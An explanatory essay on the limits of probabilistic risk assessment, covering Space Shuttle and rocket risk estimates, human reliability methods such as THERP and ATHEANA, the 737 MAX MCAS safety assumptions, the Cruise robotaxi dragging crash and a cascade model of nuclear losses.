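
NASA's Space Shuttle is an unusual case because its risk estimates can be compared with a long flight record. Several groups estimated its risk over nearly 30 years, and it flew 135 times, with two losses. Most of the figures below come from the history by Benjamin and colleagues. Those for 1985 and 1988 come from IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

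| Year | Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Scope or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co. | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | Weatherwax | About 1 in 35 | More use of historical data |
| 1985 | NASA's Johnson Space Center | 1 in 100,000 | Only a fracture of a booster's case or joints |
| 1988 | Planning Research Corp. | 1 in 78 | Launch to release of the payload |
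| 1995 | NASA | 1 in 131 | Ascent, entry and landing, with only some systems |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995, without integrating the elements |
| 2003–2010 | NASA | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full analysis, after the *Columbia* accident |

The figures vary partly because they differ in scope. The 1985 figure covers only one kind of accident, the kind that destroyed *Challenger* a year later. But scope does not explain the gap between the figures in the first two rows, which were based on similar evidence.

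According to IEEE Spectrum, the Wiggins analysts knew that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing their contract decided that this record was too pessimistic for the Shuttle because it included motors that were 10 to 20 years old. The committee told them to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, and to consider 1 in 10,000 as well because design and manufacture had improved. A later review for the US Air Force, on which Weatherwax worked, criticized an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels" and put the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100.

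The 1 in 100,000 figure had an even weaker basis. It came from worksheets in which analysts gave each possible failure a level, and a separate table equated the level for a fractured booster case with 1 in 100,000. After the *Challenger* accident, NASA's chief engineer told Congress that he thought the real risk was about that low and added that it was "our design objective", so a target had apparently come to be used as an estimate.

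Two losses in 135 flights make the lowest estimates hard to believe. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been under 1%. But if the risk was the same on every flight, two losses are compatible at the usual 95% level with anything from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 560. That range includes both 1 in 35 and 1 in 234, so the program's whole flying history is not enough to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of nearly seven.

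### The risk in hindsight

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) tried to reconstruct how the shuttle's risk had changed over time. She used NASA's latest risk model, which included what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at significant points from the first flight onwards. The calculated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12.

Newspapers reported a different number. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), citing Florida Today, reports that a new NASA safety study put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. The difference is most likely due to the ejection seats. The 1 in 12 estimate allows for the chance that they save the crew, since according to Orr its scenarios include a software error during ascent after which the seats also fail to save the crew. NASA provided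 the seats for only the first four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Launch Was Warned About Cold*, and *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a follow-up to Hamlin's work, lists disabling them among the changes that raised the risk.

A single figure for all nine early missions would then describe most of them better than it describes the first. This is an inference from how the figures fit together, and nobody at NASA seems to have explained the discrepancy in public. If it is right, the two numbers differ because only one of them includes flights that lose the vehicle while the crew ejects safely.

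Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell substantially only after the accidents exposed them. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the main reductions were about 40% from the redesign after *Challenger* and about 35% from the changes after *Columbia*.

In between, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank because of a federal directive unrelated to flight safety. More debris then struck the orbiter during launch, and the total risk rose by about 80%. That rise would more than cancel a 40% cut, since 0.6 × 1.8 is 1.08, although NASA had made other improvements in the meantime. Even a careful risk estimate from a year earlier would no longer have applied, because the vehicle had changed.

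Before the *Challenger* disaster, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the 3/n rule, those flights ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8 per flight, so they were consistent with a risk of either 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. Benjamin and colleagues cite an argument that NASA nevertheless responded to the successes by "fine-tuning" the design until it broke.

To estimate how wrong even a careful analysis would have been, Benjamin and colleagues compared two versions of the retrospective calculation. One included everything that NASA eventually learned. For the other, one of the researchers lowered the probabilities of debris strikes and booster failure to present-day values, as if neither accident had happened. The first total was about five times the second before the 25th flight and about three times the second before the 87th.

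The factor of five is useful, but it is less certain than it looks because both figures behind it are estimates. Nobody made the detailed analysis at the time, so the lower figure is a reconstruction of what somebody would have concluded from one. The higher figure comes from a model. If the risk really was 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one. The chance of one or none was about 25%, so the record neither contradicts nor confirms the model.

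Both figures also depend on a model that NASA kept revising. For example, NASA added flight software to the model partly because of analysis by Orr, and it ranked as the seventh-largest risk on the first flight, at 1 in 600. The model still omits any cause that the Shuttle's engineers never discovered. If there are such causes, even 1 in 12 would be too low.

People had evidence that the Shuttle's risk was high and set it aside. John Shannon, then the program's manager, told Florida Today that there was "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, which is true of the details. But Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35, published before most of the flights, was within a factor of about three or four of the retrospective figures. The record of other solid-fuel rockets, applied to a vehicle with two boosters, would have suggested a risk between 1 in 30 and 1 in 17 from booster failure alone.

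This is why Benjamin and colleagues class both accidents as underappreciated risks. They think engineers had found most of the unknown risks before the first flight, because much of the technology was mature and they had tested the new features extensively. The factor of five is therefore mainly evidence about scenarios that people had identified but given the wrong probability. It is much weaker evidence about scenarios that nobody listed, and an analyst who used it to correct for them would be assuming that the two kinds of scenario are alike, which the Shuttle data cannot show.

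### New rockets fail more often than old ones

Other rockets provide more data because they have failed far more often. Benjamin and colleagues collected launch records from 1957 to 1999 for 19 systems. Fifteen of these systems flew at least five times, and 28% of their first five launches failed (21 of 75). The failure rate across all launches of all 19 systems was about 7%. A new rocket was therefore about four times as likely to fail as the long-run average suggests.

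That ratio depends partly on the averaging method. Soyuz and Molniya, which Benjamin and colleagues count as one family, made 1,573 of the 3,665 launches, so they dominate the long-run figure. Rockets that failed often and were soon retired hardly affect it. If each of the 15 systems with at least five launches counts equally, the long-run failure rate is about 12%, and the ratio falls to a little over two. Both calculations show an excess of early failures, but its size is less certain than "a factor of four" suggests.

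It also varied greatly between programs. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk of Soyuz and Molniya, which the Soviet Union developed under extreme time pressure, was about ten times the part that came from known causes. For the American Atlas, the ratio was about three. For Delta it was about one, because its designers had started from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the components that had proved unreliable. Thor had already suffered the failures from which Delta benefited. (These ratios rest on a rough method. For Atlas, the initial failure rate is 10 out of 19, because it took 19 launches to produce ten failures, and other ways of analysing the same records give quite different answers.)

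In all the programs they examined, the total risk took about 40 flights to halve. They describe this as a smooth exponential decline, whereas Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps. The two findings can be reconciled, because each failure reveals a cause, engineers remove it, and the risk drops. Over dozens of failures, these drops look like a smooth curve, but the Shuttle had only two failures. For a system that rarely fails, the curve is a poor guide, because the risk may stay at its original level for years until an accident shows what was wrong.

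More recent rockets have failed less often. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers the first two flights of new American models since 1980, excluding developers with fewer than five earlier successful launches. It reports 15 failures in 151 attempts, or about 1 in 10, with a range of 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. The comparison with the earlier 28% is not quite fair, because the paper counts a substantially modified rocket as new, and many of its models were variants of Atlas and Delta. The failure rate again depends on how the event is defined, in this case on what counts as a new rocket.

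Cross and Vesely argue that risk analyses underestimate early failures because they usually describe a mature vehicle. Such analyses omit or understate design errors, poor quality control, installation mistakes and faults that only a test of the entire system would expose. The risk on a first flight can be ten times the figure for a mature vehicle. They also warn that a rocket with new technology may fail in ways that none of its predecessors did, so even the historical average would be too low.

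They propose starting from the historical average and lowering it as successful flights accumulate. For a hypothetical rocket with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid boosters, they start with a risk of about 1 in 7 and reach 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. Most of that drop comes from an assumption about how engineers use the flights, because ten successful launches alone would rule out only risks above about 1 in 4. Their schedule stops at ten flights, but at the same pace the risk would be about 1 in 170 after 24 successful flights. The Shuttle had 24 successful flights before the *Challenger* accident, and the later NASA analysis put its risk at that point at 1 in 10.

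## Can a person's response to a failure be given a probability?

In the tank example, the operator failed to act in 1 of 10 cases where the shutdown had failed, and overrode a working shutdown after 5% of controller failures. Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that tries to estimate such figures. The NRC divides it into three phases, in which analysts identify the errors people might make, add them to the risk model, and estimate a probability for each. Identifying the errors is harder than estimating their probabilities, for which analysts have detailed procedures.

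### From a task to a number

One of the most widely used methods is THERP, the technique for human error rate prediction. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories first used its underlying model to estimate how human mistakes affected the reliability of nuclear weapons. Two of them, Swain and Guttmann, applied it to power plants in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983).

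The analyst starts by breaking a job into steps small enough to match whatever data exist. The NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook advises analysts to do the job themselves, then watch experienced operators, and then ask them to slow down and explain what they are doing and why. For each step, the analyst takes a nominal human error probability, which is the estimated chance of an error in ordinary conditions. The analyst then adjusts it for performance shaping factors, such as stress, the time available, training and the quality of the displays. In its simplest form the adjustment is a multiplication:

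error probability = nominal probability × stress × time × training × interface

If the tank's shutdown fails, the operator has to stop the flow by hand. SPAR-H, a simplified method for analysts at the US nuclear regulator, uses a nominal error probability of 0.001 for carrying out an action. In this example, the analyst judges that the operator is under stress (a factor of 2), has too little time (5), has normal training (1) and is looking at a misleading display (10). The result is 0.001 × 2 × 5 × 1 × 10 = 0.1, the same as the 1 in 10 in the tank's event tree. These factors are only for illustration, though Benjamin and colleagues report that another method, CREAM, also multiplies the error probability by 5 when people continuously have too little time.

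A second analyst might consider the display merely awkward, use a factor of 2 instead of 10, and get 0.02. Both analysts have followed the method correctly, and nothing in the calculation shows which of them is right. The multiplication can also produce impossible probabilities, such as 5 when the nominal probability is 0.01 and the factors multiply to 500, so methods of this kind need a correction for very bad conditions.

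The nominal values are uncertain too. According to the NRC's draft, no experiment had ever been found with the same conditions as the task being analysed, so the values usually had to be extrapolated. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early risk assessment of US nuclear plants, analysts generally set the upper bound at 3 or 10 times the nominal value and the lower bound at a third or a tenth of it, so the wider range covers a factor of 100.

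This uncertainty does not always matter. The analysts found that substantially varying the human error probabilities hardly changed the failure probabilities of some large subsystems. Replacing 0.1 with 0.02 would hardly change the tank's true overflow frequency either, because nearly all the overflows come from the override.

### When one error makes the next more likely

People often get a second chance to correct a mistake, or a colleague checks their work. THERP therefore also needs the probability that the second attempt or the check fails when the first attempt has failed. In the draft handbook's example, an operator has to reopen two valves, side by side, after maintenance. The system works if either is open, and the chance of forgetting a valve of this type is 0.01. If the two errors were independent, the operator would forget both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But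 an operator who forgets one of two adjacent valves may be certain to forget the other, in which case the probability of forgetting both is 1 in 100.

Most pairs of tasks lie somewhere between these extremes. THERP uses five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability of a second error after a first. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas from the 1983 handbook. In the table, k is the probability of the second error on its own, and the last two columns assume that each error has a probability of 0.01 on its own.

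| Dependence | Second error after a first | Value if k = 0.01 | Probability of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1. The weight on 1 is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. The 50% weight agrees with the draft handbook's description of high dependence as roughly midway between zero and complete.

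The chosen level of dependence usually affects the result far more than k does. If the second person is more careful and k falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the probability of a second error under low dependence falls only from 0.06 to 0.051. Changing the level from low to moderate more than doubles that probability.

The draft handbook offers guidance on choosing a level of dependence but no fixed rules. Dependence increases when tasks are close together in time or space, when they belong to the same function, or when the people involved have similar training and status. The handbook's example is someone checking the arithmetic on their own tax return. Dependence is high if they add a column from the top down both times, because they may repeat the same slip, and low if they add it from the bottom up the second time. Analysts should choose the higher level when in doubt, and should be suspicious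 of very low probabilities for a pair of related errors.

Yang and Park point out that the weights of 5%, 14% and 50% never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park estimated the weights from records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. They counted how often a student who had failed one action also failed a later one, then solved the formula for the weight. For eight pairs of actions, the weights ranged from about 20% to 100%.

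Yang and Park call these results preliminary, and the counts behind them are very small. One of the estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed both actions. The estimates also depend on k, which Yang and Park could not measure directly because they thought dependence already affected every action in the experiment. They used SPAR-H's 0.001 instead. But the students failed the first action in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time, so their chance of failing the second was probably much higher than 0.001 even without dependence. In one pair, 20% of those who failed the first action also failed the second. If students would have failed that second action 20% of the time anyway, the dependence was zero rather than 20%.

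The study used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. In human reliability research, the people who make enough errors to study are often not the people whose errors the analyst needs to predict.

### Actions that nobody listed

THERP works best for errors of omission, in which someone skips a step or a whole task. A procedure with 20 steps gives the analyst 20 possible omissions to consider. An error of commission is a wrong action, which by Swain's definition, quoted by Benjamin and colleagues, can be a required task done incorrectly or an extra action that the system did not require. The tank operator's override was an extra action, as was throttling the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island.

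Analysts can list some errors of commission. The Reactor Safety Study included cases where an operator reached for the right switch and turned a nearby one by mistake. But no procedure lists everything an operator might do for a reason of their own. A panel with 200 switches allows 200 wrong actions at any moment and about 40,000 sequences of two. Most would be harmless, and operators would never attempt most of the rest. To find the few that matter, analysts have to know what the operator might believe.

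The NRC's draft acknowledges that analysts can always overlook an important extra action, although a more detailed task analysis makes them more likely to find it. Benjamin and colleagues compare errors of commission to unknown risks, because analysts do not anticipate them and usually leave them out of the model. They compare omissions to underappreciated risks, because analysts knew about them but estimated their probability badly, at least in early assessments.

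ATHEANA, a technique for human event analysis, tries to make the search manageable by starting with the situation. Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues introduced it in a report for the US nuclear regulator. According to the NRC, its purpose is to represent the kinds of behaviour seen in real accidents and near misses. Analysts look for "error-forcing contexts", combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make an unsafe action likely. A panel of experts then estimates the probability of the action in each context. The calculation has this form, with a sum over all the contexts found:

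P(unsafe action) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe action in that context)

For the tank, an analyst would ask when an operator might think it right to override a working shutdown. This could happen when the display is stuck at a normal level, particularly if the operator has seen false alarms before. If the display sticks this way in 10% of controller failures, and half of operators would then override the shutdown, an override occurs in 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%, of controller failures, as in the original example.

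If the estimate is split in two, maintenance records may show how often the display sticks, so experts need to judge only the operator's reaction. Splitting it also guards against the common mistake of estimating that reaction without considering what the display shows. An expert asked how often trained operators override a shutdown may think of ordinary days and answer 1 in 1,000, but might well answer 1 in 2 if asked how often they would do so when the display shows a normal level.

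ATHEANA does not produce a complete list, because there is no natural list of contexts either. If nobody thinks of the stuck display, the override gets no probability. IDHEAS, a newer method from the NRC, also relies on a panel of experts for its error probabilities. It covers errors that trained control-room crews make while performing required responses, which makes the task better defined but leaves out much of what an operator might do on their own initiative.

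### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when an analysis gets the context wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. It activated in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

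Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and, if the movement continued, would follow the procedure they had learned for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models.

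On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements would be for the systems that supported MCAS, so an assumption about pilots influenced how reliable those systems had to be.

Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a fault that could make MCAS do this. In the accidents, a false sensor reading activated MCAS. It also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings.

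Boeing said it had wanted to evaluate the pilots' response regardless of the cause. This would have been reasonable if the cause made no difference to what the pilots experienced. In event tree terms, Boeing considered how pilots would respond if the stabilizer moved, but it needed to know how they would respond if this happened while several other warnings suggested different problems.

The NTSB compared three flights with this fault:

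- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements before they noticed a pattern. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good. They flew on to their destination.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
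- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew discussed the trim switches and apparently switched them off. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Later data suggest that the electric trim was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

The crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian flight is especially hard to represent in an event tree. The tree might contain a branch called "pilots switch off electric trim", and an analyst would count the crew's response as a success because they apparently did this. But the aircraft was already out of trim by then, and the switches do not seem to have stayed off.

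The first Lion Air crew used the expected procedure and landed safely, which shows that recovery was possible. But they recognised the problem only after several activations, so their flight does not support the original assessment's assumption of an immediate response. Nor can anyone calculate an error rate from these flights, since there are only three, and investigators knew about them because two had crashed.

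The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered in its safety assessment how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. The NTSB's chairman explained that the agency did not analyse the pilots' actions in its report, but left that to the accident investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

The NTSB also cited a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which found no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. This is surprising, because THERP had existed for decades. The finding may mean that existing methods were not good enough for a specific cockpit. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but was concerned that certification still did not require them. It recommended that the FAA develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots and require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure.

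If Boeing's analysts had calculated an error rate by observing pilots in the same simulator tests, it would not necessarily have helped, because the tests did not reproduce everything that one faulty sensor would do in the cockpit. The analysts needed to trace those effects first.

### Comparing predictions with real crews

Researchers have tested human reliability methods by comparing their predictions with what crews do in simulators. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews of licensed operators dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube in a research simulator at Halden, Norway. They faced a basic version of the accident and a complex one that hid some of the usual signs. Without seeing the crews' results, 13 teams of analysts, most using different methods, estimated the probability that crews would fail at particular actions and described what might cause trouble.

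In the basic version, one of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time, compared with seven in the complex version. In another part of the complex version, a relief valve had not closed fully, as at Three Mile Island. For seven crews the indicator wrongly showed that it was closed, and none of them shut the backup valve within the five minutes allowed. The other seven had a correct indicator, and all of them shut it. A single probability for this action would have been badly wrong for at least one of the two situations.

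The analysts could often tell difficult actions from easy ones. They were less successful at predicting how crews would get into difficulty, and some were too optimistic about the hardest actions. Estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. These differences could have come from the methods or from the people using them. A later US study tried to separate the two by having several teams apply each method to scenarios in an American plant's training simulator. Teams using the same method still reached different results, partly because some had analysed the task more thoroughly than others.

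The studies were a better test of how actions were ranked than of the probabilities assigned to them. If none of 14 crews fails at an action, the true failure probability could still be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level, so the data cannot distinguish an estimate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. The organisers also told the analysts which failures to assess, so the results provide little evidence of whether the analysts would have identified those failures on their own.

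### Automating the search for errors

Some recent work tries to find likely errors automatically. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *InSight-R*, recorded people's clicks and cursor movements as they used a digital reactor control interface. Their software maps the interface and marks where users made errors or took unusually long. Any procedure step that uses one of these places becomes a candidate for the list of human errors.

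Xiao and colleagues tried it on six graduate students, who produced about three hours of data while looking up readings such as pressures and temperatures. The researchers offered a reward to the fastest student to put the group under pressure. The students made errors on 12 paths through the interface, all of them errors of commission. The researchers attribute the lack of omissions to a card on which the students ticked off each step.

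An expert who judged mainly by which screens seemed demanding would have concentrated on two parts of the interface. The software also marked simpler tasks elsewhere, which is useful because people make mistakes on easy tasks too. But it marked some of these tasks because the students had just made errors on them. Xiao and colleagues did not check whether the marked steps would predict the errors of new users, let alone those of licensed operators, although they argue that more data would solve this problem.

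They also trained a small neural network to rate the interface for each task, using the number of items on the screen, the similarity of their names and the distance the cursor had to travel. Its ratings matched those of experts 87.5% of the time on average, but the dataset was very small and accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 100% across its five parts. Because the network was trained on expert ratings, it learned to reproduce expert judgement rather than to predict errors.

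The students' errors of commission were also ones that analysts can already list, because each student made them while attempting an assigned task. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to override a safeguard, and software trained on recorded behaviour cannot flag an action that no one has yet taken.

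## Why is the impact hard to bound once a failure can spread?

In the tank example, a fire costs £50 million. Whoever estimated this assumed that the chain of events stops at some point, probably after one tank has burnt out. If one fire in five spreads to the neighbouring tanks and does another £450 million of damage, the average fire costs £140 million, so the expected loss nearly triples even though every frequency in the event tree stays the same.

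Harm in a human-machine system has no clear limit comparable to a fire's fuel supply, because people and machines keep acting after the first harm and can add to it.

### The robotaxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which ran her over. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes, reconstructing the crash to a fraction of a second.

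| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
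| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The car moved the second time because of how its own software estimated the impact. After a collision, the software ranked the severity by the likelihood of injury and chose a manoeuvre to match. Just before this collision, the lidar sensors, which locate objects with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore judged that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact, which required the car to pull over to the outermost lane. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop.

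The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software used a map that mislabelled the lane's edge, so it did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed to the crash.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in traffic may cause another crash. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop, which may not be the lowest-risk option. Here the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended after 20 because the pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and one wheel's speed no longer matched the others', which the software treated as a vehicle fault. The software never identified a person under the car, although a side camera showed her legs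 throughout.

An analyst estimating the severity of the collision alone would have considered the speed of impact and the wheel that ran over the pedestrian. The estimate would have been the same whether the car then stayed where it was or dragged her 20 or 100 feet. Cruise attributes her serious injuries to the whole sequence without dividing them between the impact and the dragging, so there is no separate figure for the harm the dragging added. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

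The second movement was also easier to prevent than the first impact. Koopman argues that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane. But Exponent calculated that the car would have had to begin braking the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent also concluded, however, that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the company could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second.

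Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles, and this was the first time one had been involved in injuring a pedestrian, so those miles gave the company no earlier example of what the software would do next. Later that month, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate covers how often such collisions could happen, but not how much harm each would do. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, warned in the recall notice for 950 vehicles that movement after a crash could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

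In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) suggests giving each state of an autonomous machine a range of severities instead of a single value. For a car that has stopped with a person underneath, the range would run from no further injury to the injuries the person would suffer if the car moved again and dragged them 100 feet. But an analyst who had not thought of the car moving again would have set the upper end too low.

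The chain of consequences for Cruise continued for weeks. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. According to the Quinn Emanuel investigation, staff did not mention it in meetings with regulators but played or tried to play a video of it and waited for questions, and a poor internet connection probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Cruise stopped operating its driverless fleet, its chief executive left, and, as Koopman reports, it cut 24% of its workforce. An analyst estimating injuries could end the scenario 8.8 seconds after the impact, but one estimating the company's losses would have needed to predict how its staff would behave in meetings with regulators.

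### A model of spreading damage

The robotaxi added one harmful action to the first. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, model a chain that can have any number of steps. An initiating event, the first level, does damage S₀. At every level, the chain has probability β (beta) of continuing to another, which does Λ (lambda) times as much damage as the level before. Otherwise it stops.

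To find the average damage, consider one level at a time. The chain reaches level k only if it continues k times in a row, which has probability βᵏ. That level then does damage ΛᵏS₀, so it contributes (βΛ)ᵏS₀ to the average. Adding up all the levels gives a geometric series:

expected total damage = S₀ × (1 + βΛ + (βΛ)² + …) = S₀ / (1 − βΛ), provided that βΛ is below 1

(The formula for total damage that Sornette and colleagues print leaves out the first term, the initial damage itself. With their version, the averages below would each be smaller by S₀.)

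Suppose that each level does three times the damage of the one before.

| β, the chance of continuing | βΛ | Expected total damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.5 × S₀ |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 10 × S₀ |
| 0.33 | 0.99 | 100 × S₀ |
| 1/3 or more | 1 or more | No finite value |

Raising β by 10%, from 0.30 to 0.33, multiplies the expected damage by ten, whereas an input that was 10% too low in the tank's event tree made the overflow frequency only 10% too low. Few analysts could tell those two values of β apart. To estimate a probability near 0.3 to within 0.03 at 95% confidence, they would have to observe about 900 occasions on which damage could have spread, and assume that β was the same on all of them.

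### How the average can be infinite

The same model gives the chance of a very large loss. If Λ is greater than 1, the last levels do most of the damage, so a chain that reaches level n does damage of roughly ΛⁿS₀. The chance of getting at least that far is βⁿ. For a loss of size s, the number of levels needed is therefore about n = ln(s/S₀) / ln Λ, and substituting this into βⁿ gives:

P(damage ≥ s) ≈ (s/S₀)^(−μ), where μ = ln(1/β) / ln Λ

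This is a power law, and μ (mu) is its tail exponent. When μ is smaller, the chance of a loss falls more slowly as its size increases, and the tail is said to be "heavier". If μ is 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare.

When Λ varies from level to level, the exponent μ should satisfy β × E[Λ^μ] = 1, where E stands for the average. Sornette and colleagues print the condition as E[Λ^μ] = 1, which cannot be right for a chain that may stop at any level. If Λ is a constant greater than 1, the only solution to their version is μ = 0, whatever the value of β. With β included, a constant Λ gives the exponent derived above, which they also use in the rest of the paper.

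The formula for μ implies that βΛ is 1 or more when μ is 1 or less. Each level then adds at least as much to the average as the level before it, so the sum grows without limit. Any single accident still ends and causes a finite loss, but the average loss does not settle down as accidents accumulate. With μ at 0.7, if a record contains ten times as many accidents, its largest loss will typically be about 27 times as big and its average loss nearly three times as big. An analyst can always calculate the average of past losses, but here the result depends heavily on how many accidents are in the record.

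### Predicted and recorded nuclear losses

Sornette and colleagues built the model to explain a gap between predicted and actual losses in the nuclear industry, which has used PRA for decades. They first compared predictions with the number of severe accidents. The table uses the most pessimistic of the typical predictions for light-water reactors, the most common type.

| | Predicted per reactor-year | Expected in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years | Observed |
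|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 to 4 |

The core damage accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The higher counts include Fukushima's three damaged reactors as separate events. Three Mile Island released little radioactive material, so it is not in the second row.

Sornette and colleagues call the discrepancies worrisome but warn that the numbers are too small for broad conclusions. That caution is right for core damage, because there would be an 8% to 19% chance of three or more accidents even if the prediction were correct. The large releases are much stronger evidence against the predictions, since the chance of two or more would be about 1% at most. But one of the two was at Chernobyl, whose reactor was a graphite-moderated Soviet design, not a light-water reactor.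 Fukushima alone is less surprising, because the chance of at least one large release was 10% to 14%.

Counting Fukushima as three events would unfairly strengthen the statistics, because a single tsunami led to all three. But Fukushima does illustrate a weakness in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Sornette and colleagues note that PRA usually treats each reactor as a single unit in an ideal environment, so it doesn't account for one wave disabling several reactors at once.

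To study more than a handful of disasters, Sornette and colleagues used a database compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. It lists 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. When Sornette and colleagues compared them with a curve of predicted losses from the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s, they concluded that the predicted frequencies were too low by a factor of about 100 for losses above $1 billion.

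They then fitted the cascade model to both sets of losses. The last two columns below follow from their fitted values.

| | β | Λ | Tail exponent μ | Expected total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted losses | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 18 × S₀ |
| Recorded losses | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.54 | No finite value |

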